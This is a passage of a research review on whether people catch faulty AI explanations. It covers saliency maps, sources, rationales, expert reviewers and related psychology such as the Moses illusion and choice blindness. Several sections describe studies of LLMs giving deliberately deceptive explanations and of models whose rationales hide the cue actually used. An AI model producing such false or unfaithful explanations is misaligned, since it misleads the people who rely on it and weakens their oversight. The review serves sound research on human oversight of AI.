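Participants' think-aloud comments suggest why feature weights did harm. People who were unsure of the answer looked for something wrong in the weights, found nothing they could confidently dispute and accepted the AI's answer. One participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less", even when the words were uninformative.

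### Text and saliency maps on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each examined 80 chest X-rays. For each image, an AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a short written rationale and 20 with both.

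When the AI was wrong, people who had only the text were less accurate than people who had only the map (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3 points). When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people with only the text were more accurate than those two groups, by 6.6 and 5.7 points respectively. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats. People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only the text and 63.8% on average with the other formats.

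This looks like persuasion, because text made people readier to accept the AI's suggestion, which helped when the suggestion was right and hurt when it was wrong. People also took longest on average with text, at 42.8 seconds per image, compared with 39.6 with a map and 36.0 with no explanation. They nevertheless ranked text as the best format and maps as the worst. They also thought the AI with maps was less accurate than the AI with text, though the researchers had made all the versions equally accurate.

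Text and maps together did better, raising accuracy over no explanation when good explanations accompanied right answers and poor ones accompanied wrong answers. Three radiologists had rated the explanations by how much correct information they contained. The paper reports the gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. The gain remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other differences did not.

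This is probably because each format helps people check the other. If a rationale describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, the mismatch is easy to see. A reader who has only the text must search the image for the fluid, while one who has only the map must guess what the AI found in the highlighted area.

No format helped when the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis but its explanation pointed to real findings relevant to that diagnosis. In those cases, text explanations made people 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation. The explanations themselves may have contained no errors to catch, since the decisive cue was elsewhere in the X-ray or in the patient's history.

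### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Sources let readers check an answer without relying on the AI's own wording. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sources on 308 adults in the United States in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

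In the table, d′ and the criterion count rejecting a wrong answer as a catch and rejecting a right answer as a false alarm. Both are approximate because they come from the pooled rates.

| Shown with the answer | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
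| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative values occur because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. The changes between rows are more informative. Adding an explanation mainly made people more inclined to accept answers. It raised the criterion by about 0.25, with or without sources, and had a small and inconsistent effect on d′. Adding sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It raised d′ by about 0.5 without an explanation and 0.3 with one, and barely changed the criterion.

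The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and didn't open them. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people open sources. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the ones AI systems provide.

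Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

The contradictions therefore seem to have helped, although they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. More worryingly, about seven in ten people accepted an answer when the evidence against it was in the same short paragraph. In Park and colleagues' study, 69% of people reported a contradiction when asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. The tasks were very different, but part of the gap may come from whether readers were asked to look for errors.

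### Rationales for law-test questions and visual puzzles

Written explanations can do more than persuade. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. Each group of 20 saw the AI's answers with a different kind of support. "Recovery" in the table means a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

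| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Rationale written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Rationale written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students with the model's rationales accepted more right answers and recovered from more wrong ones, so the rationales did more than persuade them. This fits the verification-cost account, since an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to judge an argument about it. A reader can check each step of the rationale against the question, and an argument for a wrong option must contain an error.

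It fits less well with Fok and Weld's table, which lists rationales for logical reasoning questions as not allowing verification. They based that entry on the earlier study from which Cohen and colleagues took the expert rationales. How easy a rationale is to check seems to depend on how it is written as well as on the task.

The rise in recovery is less certain than the rise in accuracy. Students corrected 38 of 80 answers instead of 22, all on the same four questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error, and it compares individual groups only on accuracy. Accuracy clearly improved, from 48.5% with the answer alone to 72.5% with the model's rationales. Even with the rationales, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

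The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In a study with 100 students, an AI that was right 60% of the time raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the type of support made no significant difference. Students with written rationales recovered from only 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The rationales may have done harm, but the differences in recovery across the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

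Another 27 students solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers find it hard to translate a verbal explanation into shapes. The written maze directions had the same drawback. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the rationales for the puzzles, while ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT questions, so better rationales could explain some or all of the difference.

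### Evidence beside the explanation

People are more likely to look at evidence when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Each verdict appeared on the same screen as two evidence documents, which participants could open with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

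| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The three groups did not differ significantly, and d′ was about 1.0 in each. The explanations neither persuaded people much nor helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to evidence. That is a fair reading, but every group had the evidence, so the study can't show that the evidence prevented overreliance. Answering "do more research" was also easy, because it let people reject a verdict without working out the right one.

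In the group with no explanation, 83% of people opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. These figures are much higher than the share who clicked on sources in Kim and colleagues' study. An explanation can save people the trouble of reading the evidence, which is fine if it summarises the evidence correctly. But if it leaves out an inconvenient sentence, people who read only the explanation never see the decisive cue.

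The task may have encouraged people to study the AI's output. In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and several people read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim.

### False reasons that hold together

Explanations can persuade people even when the reasons are false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate how true 20 statements were, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Some people rated news headlines and others rated trivia. Both groups then saw feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. The feedback was a true-or-false label, with or without an explanation, and could be honest or deceptive.

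False explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than an incorrect label alone did. People who did well on tests of reflective thinking were not reliably protected. But people found an explanation less credible if it was logically invalid, meaning it appeared to support the AI's claim but did not.

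This result is consistent with the LSAT result. Readers have a chance of catching a flaw in an argument's logic because everything they need is on the page. But a valid argument can start from a false premise. In the paper's example, an AI blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and cites two real manufacturing processes. If those processes emitted huge amounts of greenhouse gas, the conclusion might follow, but a reader has to know, or look up, that there is no evidence they do. Presenting the argument more clearly would make its logic easier to follow, but could also make the false premise more convincing.

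Logical gaps aren't always easy to see either. Deleting a necessary premise makes an argument strictly invalid, yet Park and colleagues' participants missed omissions more often than any other flaw.

Which format helps therefore depends on where the decisive evidence is. A source can expose a false premise if reviewers open it. Reviewers can see an omitted alternative if the explanation has to cover the other options too, as in Fok and Weld's example of the three exits. Similarly, if a radiology AI had to give the evidence for both heart failure and pneumonia, a doctor could compare the two. But if the rationale for a chest X-ray reading never mentions the corner tag that influenced the network, no change of layout can reveal that influence.

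### Rejecting an answer and faulting its explanation

None of these experiments asked people to flag faulty explanations, so none provides a detection rate. Danry and colleagues measured changes in belief. The others measured whether people rejected or corrected the AI's wrong answers, which is a different skill from spotting a faulty explanation. Ten times in Chen and colleagues' study, someone correctly identified a profession on their own and then switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing feature weights. In four of these cases, which a count of rejected answers would miss, the person disagreed with the explanation but accepted the answer anyway. One reason for disagreeing was that the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

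Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring how people judge the explanations themselves, by asking how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, people rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost the same, at an average of 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. When they had sources to compare the explanations with, the averages were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones.

Rejection rates are even less informative when a right answer comes with a wrong explanation. Kayser and colleagues' study included such cases, and text-only explanations produced the highest accuracy in them, possibly because people who saw only text were less likely to notice how poor the explanation was, or less bothered by it.

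## What reviewer expertise adds

Professional chick sexers can tell newly hatched males from females with over 98% accuracy after looking at each bird for about half a second. They look at the bead, a pinhead-sized swelling inside the vent. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, wanted to know why this skill is so hard to learn. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. By comparing the circled parts, they found that the bead is convex in males and flat or concave in females.

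They then asked 36 students and faculty members who had never done the job to judge 18 photographs, nine of each sex. About half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. All 36 judged the photographs again in a different order, without learning which of their first answers had been right. Five professionals judged the same photographs.

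| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | |

Assuming the novices were not biased towards answering "male" or "female", the sheet raised their d′ from about 0.5 to 2.0. Without the sheet, most of them had assumed that a prominent bead meant a male, so they tended to misclassify males with small beads and females with large, concave ones. The decisive cue was the bead's shape rather than its more noticeable size.

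The test was harder than the professionals' usual work, so their 72% doesn't mean that a minute of reading beats decades of practice. The photographs came from a catalogue of rare and difficult cases, and a sexer holding a live bird can press on the bead to bring out its shape. In one photograph a concave bead looked convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. After reading the sheet, the novices started to make the same mistakes as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across the 18 photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The professionals estimated that it takes about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, but several years to learn all the rare types.

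Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. Biederman and Shiffrar had to work out what the cue was before they could teach it in a minute. Someone could now write an equally short lesson about hospital tags on X-rays, because Zech and colleagues have described them, but not about a spurious signal that nobody has found.

### Knowing the subject, the model and the format

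A reviewer of AI explanations can be an expert in the subject, in how models fail, or in reading a particular kind of explanation. A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like. A machine-learning engineer may not, but knows that a network can learn to recognise a hospital by the tags on its scans. Someone practised at reading saliency maps knows what a bright patch does and doesn't show.

A reviewer may need all of this knowledge to catch a fault. To object to a bright patch on the corner tag, a reviewer has to understand what the patch means, know that the tag is not a sign of disease, and believe that a model might use it anyway. An engineer without medical training could do this, since a metal tag is obviously not part of a lung. But if the bright patch were on a rib or the edge of the heart, the engineer might not know whether that was reasonable.

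### Clinicians and a model that responded to age

Medical knowledge alone gave clinicians little protection in an experiment from 2022 and early 2023. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

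The study included two cases without AI help and six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. They randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps, a form of saliency map, with the predictions.

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In one example, the bright areas cover the collarbones, chest bones and spine of a patient who did not have pneumonia.

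Without the AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. It would be safer to say that they found no clear benefit, since the interval includes gains large enough to undo more than half of the loss. Even with the largest of those gains, the clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

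The experiment measured diagnoses, so it didn't directly test the opening claim of the university's article, that clinicians can't catch bad AI advice even with an explanation. A clinician could have seen that the model was relying on bones, ignored its prediction and still made the wrong diagnosis. Clinicians working alone were wrong about a quarter of the time.

The highlighted bones were not faint, and any clinician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs. Sarah Jabbour thinks clinicians also have to understand what the explanation means. Many probably weren't looking for this kind of fault either, since Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because the researchers did not randomly give some clinicians a lesson on biased models or heat maps.

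Jabbour and colleagues suggest more training with the explanations. They also think text descriptions might work better than images, though later results from Kayser and colleagues are evidence against using text alone.

Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans also gained little from saliency maps in an experiment covered by a 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, then to 88.5% when they also saw the maps, and the second increase could be due to chance. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the maps could have helped in one group and hurt in the other. The review rated this study as one of only eight with a low risk of bias.

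### Legal workers who knew the AI was probably wrong

If clinicians miss faults because they don't expect any, a warning should help. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, tested a strong version of this idea with people who had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal roles. Participants had to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

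In the first study, participants had seven minutes per statement and little reason to expect an error. They saw the prediction of Flan-T5-3B, a small language model, and how confident it was. Some also saw the words that had most influenced the prediction, or similar cases from its training data. Depending on the version, people were right in 76% to 87% of cases when the model was right, but in only 14% to 28% when it was wrong. In the versions with explanations, they were right in about 15% of the cases the model got wrong. When both the person and the model were wrong, they gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, whereas independent mistakes would match about half the time because there were two wrong answers available.

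In the second study, the researchers used only cases that the model had got wrong. They warned 43 people that the AI had most likely made a mistake and showed them its explanations. Across 73 judgements, the participants' F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken answers, was only 34.2%.

Errors in the answer key explain part of this poor result. Several participants objected to the official answers, so one of the researchers rechecked 29 judgements and changed the official answer in 11 of them. The participants' F1 score on those 29 then rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The new figure is probably too high, because the researcher changed an answer only when the change agreed with a participant's reasoning. Still, the experts were clearly better than they first appeared. The 14% to 28% in the first study may also be too low, since the cases a good model gets "wrong" will include a disproportionate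 share of the answer key's mistakes.

The warning could also have misled people about what to look for. Participants often found the highlighted words useful for finding the relevant part of the contract, but the model had apparently found the right clause and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A reviewer who expects a faulty model to rely on the wrong part of the input, as the biased X-ray model did, might check less carefully after seeing the right clause highlighted. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore recommend telling reviewers that a model can identify the correct evidence and still be wrong. Knowledge of how models fail seems to help most when it is this specific. The study doesn't show how much the warning helped, because no unwarned group judged the same cases. It also had no lay participants.

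### Physicians who edit AI drafts

Physicians who check AI-drafted messages and notes know the subject well, but many errors don't look wrong to them. In the experiment with 20 primary care physicians, at least 13 missed the error in each of the four flawed drafts, and 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, according to PcMED Project. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. So for each flawed draft, roughly four or more of the 20 physicians edited it but left the error in, which means that not all of the misses can be explained by a failure to read.

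In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing an AI's draft. Many of their edits adapted a generic answer to local practice or to what patients expected. This takes expertise, but a doctor can do it throughout a message without asking whether its facts are true. The drafts were generally accurate, and the researchers also saw signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests.

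Expertise can help a reviewer judge how serious an error is without helping them notice it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was moderate. A doctor knows how much that could change the treatment, but would have to check the patient's record to find the error, because "severe aortic stenosis" is an ordinary phrase.

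Some errors are much easier for clinicians to catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that only one of six physicians left in treatments the AI had invented, and that this physician was the least experienced. If experience made no difference, there was still a one-in-six chance of that result. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to catch because they often make no sense in context.

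If doctors catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, the drafts they approve should contain fewer errors, but a larger share of those should be subtle. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found this pattern. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, against a comparison figure of 0.69. A larger share of the remaining errors involved clinical reasoning, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care or to consider other diagnoses. An automated system identified the errors, so these numbers depend on its accuracy. Clinicians may also have passed over some drafts for reasons unrelated to errors.

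### Teachers who check an AI's ratings

None of these medical studies gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, but *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both. Its AI system rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and writes a rationale for each rating. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's ratings and rationales, stated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own ratings.

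The researchers replaced some of the AI's ratings with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors. An agreement score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as flagging a rating. Participants flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the ratings that were about right, for a d′ of about 1.1. The table compares errors of different sizes, using the same 10% false-alarm rate to calculate d′.

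| Distance from the AI's original rating | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

The participants could clearly tell good ratings from bad ones, although they were reluctant to object (the overall criterion was about 0.7). What they were detecting is less clear, because Dong and colleagues describe altering the scores but don't mention rewriting the rationales. If the rationales stayed the same, a participant might have seen a score of 1 for a video's examples beside a paragraph that praised them. Missing more than half of such mismatches would be a poor result. If the researchers rewrote the rationales to match, the participants had to check the video, and catching 44% of the errors looks better.

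The effect of size also isn't quite an effect of salience, because all the reviewers had already rated the videos. A planted score far from the AI's original was probably far from their own too, so they could disagree with it without reading the rationale.

Participants revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was about right. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts recognised problems but did not act on them. But keeping one's own rating is often the right response to a bad AI score. Only 17% of the revisions made after seeing a planted error moved towards the wrong score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. Missed errors did little damage here, probably because participants had already given their own ratings, whereas a doctor who starts from an AI's draft has no earlier answer to keep.

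Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge, so their detection rates are little help in judging what subject expertise adds. A more informative case is a mistake nobody had planted, in a biology video that placed DNA replication in prophase I, the first stage of meiosis, when it actually happens before the cell starts to divide. All 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake, and a cell biologist would probably have noticed it at once. In this one case, the decisive cue seems to have been inconspicuous only to people who didn't know the subject.

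### Better discrimination or more suspicion

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Everyone took a short lesson on how to praise students effectively, then judged whether tutors' remarks were effective praise. They judged 20 remarks without help and 80 with help from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. Participants saw either GPT-4's answer only or its answer with a written rationale, highlighted words, or both.

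The table averages results across the four kinds of AI help. The rows for people working alone show how often they disagreed with the answer the AI would have given. The d′ and criterion values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Group | Disagreed with wrong AI answers | Disagreed with right AI answers | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, alone | 48.4% | 25.1% | 0.63 | 0.36 |
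| Lay people, alone | 46.4% | 22.3% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Tutors, with AI | 30.5% | 18.1% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Lay people, with AI | 20.4% | 10.8% | 0.41 | 1.03 |

With the AI's help, the tutors rejected wrong answers at a rate ten percentage points higher than the lay people did, but they also rejected more right answers. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was the same as the lay people's, so they were more suspicious of the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

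The tutors' extra suspicion lowered their accuracy because the AI was usually right. With its help, tutors were correct 71.6% of the time and lay people 75.5%. If the rates in the table stayed the same, tutors would be more accurate than lay people only with an AI that was wrong more than about 42% of the time. The difference between the groups was statistically significant when highlighted words accompanied the AI's written rationale, but not when the AI gave only the rationale.

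This is a weak test of subject knowledge, though. Working alone, the tutors were no more accurate than the lay people (69.6% against 71.4%), so either the short lesson had closed any gap or the tutors' experience had never given them an advantage at this task. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. The results show that experienced people can be more suspicious without being more discerning, but they don't show what happens when the experts know more than the lay people.

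*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) cites an earlier study as finding that experts may have a lower opinion of AI advice than non-experts but still make about as many errors when the advice is wrong. In Levy and colleagues' experiment on reasoning text, people with a STEM background were no better than others at guessing which sentences had mattered. Technical education may not help much when the decisive evidence isn't in the text.

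None of these experiments had experts and novices flag faults in the same set of flawed and sound explanations. Park and colleagues tested online workers, the studies of AI drafts tested physicians, and Dong and colleagues tested teachers without a lay comparison group. Comparing detection rates across different tasks would tell us little about expertise. A better experiment would give the same explanations to subject specialists, machine-learning engineers and lay people, and train a random half of each group in the format. Omissions would be an especially good test, because a specialist is more likely than a novice to know that a step is needed, but also more likely to fill it in without noticing that it was missing.

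## How people judge explanations given by other people

People often fill in missing steps and correct small slips in each other's explanations, usually without noticing. Reviewers may miss errors in AI explanations because they treat every explanation this way, whoever wrote it. Most of the relevant psychology experiments did not involve AI, so they can show that people miss similar errors elsewhere, but can only suggest by analogy that reviewers miss errors in AI explanations for the same reasons.

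### A false name in a familiar question

When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but people who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing was wrong. The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

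Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested 914 people in four experiments. Each person answered 40 questions, half of which contained a false detail, and could always mark a question as unanswerable. In the first experiment, 98 students chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 1.0.

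Ignorance explains little of the illusion. In the second experiment, 200 people later answered direct questions such as who took the animals onto the Ark. When the researchers excluded questions about facts that people didn't know, the share of faulty questions answered as if they were sound fell only from 54% to 52%. This experiment replaced the answer "can't say" with "This question can't be answered in this form", and people wrongly chose that option for only 2% of sound questions. The participants also differed between experiments, so the clearer wording may not fully explain the low rate.

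Financial incentives helped a little. In the third experiment, some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for an average of 8.1 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 9.6 for students with no money at stake. A larger bonus also helped in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies, but people there knew they had to check the path, whereas a reader of the Moses question has no particular reason to check the name.

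People can read a false word and still miss the error. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes an earlier experiment that measured how long people spent reading each word. They spent at least as long on the false word when they missed the error as when they caught it. Kamas and colleagues think readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches. This would explain why people are more likely to miss the error when Moses replaces Noah in a question about the ark than when Nixon does, since Moses has more in common with Noah.

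If reviewers read AI explanations the same way, they should have the most trouble catching errors that closely resemble the truth. The AI summary that called a moderate aortic stenosis "severe" would be an example, although its reader would need the patient's record to catch the error. People who miss the Moses error already know the fact they need.

### Making the false word stand out

Kamas and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when the decisive cue is easier to notice. In half of the questions, they put the key word in capitals, such as "MOSES" in a faulty question or "NOAH" in a sound one. The capitals drew attention to the word without indicating whether the question was faulty. They ran the experiment twice, and the second time counted only questions about facts the participant knew. The d′ values below come from the pooled rates.

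| Experiment | Key word | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 40 people | Normal | 48% | 4% | 1.70 |
| First, 40 people | Capitals | 62% | 9% | 1.65 |
| Second, 36 people | Normal | 53% | 4% | 1.83 |
| Second, 36 people | Capitals | 66% | 6% | 1.97 |

The capitals raised the detection rate by 13 or 14 percentage points, but they also made people flag more sound questions. Pooled d′ hardly changed in the first experiment, but Kamas and colleagues calculated a different measure of discriminability for each participant and found a small but statistically significant improvement in both experiments. On either measure, much of the gain in detection came from people becoming more willing to flag any question. Even when the false word was in capitals, people still answered about a quarter of the faulty questions as if they were sound.

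This kind of experiment is missing for AI explanations. If the result also holds for them, highlighting the right part of an explanation would help reviewers less than the rise in detection rate suggests. But a short trivia question is very different from a page of reasoning, where finding the right sentence may take most of the effort.

Another of their experiments tested whether people miss errors because they are busy answering the question. Half of the 52 participants answered as usual, and the others only had to say whether each question was faulty. Those who only looked for faults flagged 62% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, while the other group flagged 40% and 5%. They were not significantly better at telling the two kinds apart. The comparison is imperfect because people who had to answer could also say "don't know", but it suggests that telling people to look for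 errors can make them more suspicious without making them more discerning.

Hard-to-read text also seems to have a mixed effect. *The Moses illusion* reports that a difficult font helped people catch misleading questions but led them to answer fewer valid questions correctly.

### Learning from what is absent

Newman, Wolff and Hearst showed in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (1980) that people find it harder to learn from something that isn't there than from something that is. In one task, people saw sets of three-letter strings, learned which string in each set was special, and had to work out why. They needed about 34 sets on average when the special string was the only one with a T, but nobody worked it out when it was the only one without a T.

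According to Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, people are slower and less confident when reporting that a visual stimulus is absent than when reporting that it is present. Their confidence in reports of absence is also a poorer guide to whether they are right.

These findings make it less surprising that reviewers overlook omissions, but they don't explain every case. People in the letter task didn't know which letter mattered, but a radiologist who reads a rationale for pneumonia may already expect it to mention heart failure and can check whether it does. The letter task is a closer match for a reviewer who doesn't know what a complete explanation would contain.

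### The illusion of explanatory depth

A reviewer who feels that an explanation makes sense has little reason to search it for gaps, and people often feel they understand things better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this overconfidence, which they called the "illusion of explanatory depth", in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.

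Participants first rated how well they understood a set of items. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding of each one, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

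In three studies in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023), people who explained one thing, such as how a zip works, then reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. The usual interpretation is that people discover gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something. That doesn't easily account for this result, because writing about zips can't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow. Explaining one thing may make people more modest in general, or change what they think a high rating means.

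*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who opens a zip every day can easily feel they understand how it works. A doctor who uses an AI system every day could make the same mistake.

None of this work measures error detection. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own knowledge and did not look for faults in anyone's explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to outside sources, including AI, will make such illusions worse, but it is an essay and doesn't test the claim.

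### Reasons for choices that people did not make

People can also give convincing explanations that can't be the real reasons for what they did. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice, but on three of the 15 trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

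In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, researchers swapped faces that participants had chosen for other faces. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the substituted face had. This failure to notice is called "choice blindness", and according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have also found it in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

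*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* also compares the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices, and reports no significant difference in features of the language such as how certain, specific, emotional and complex it was. Anyone who had only the transcripts would therefore have struggled to tell the two apart, much as a reader can't tell from a model's derivation whether an unmentioned hint produced the answer.

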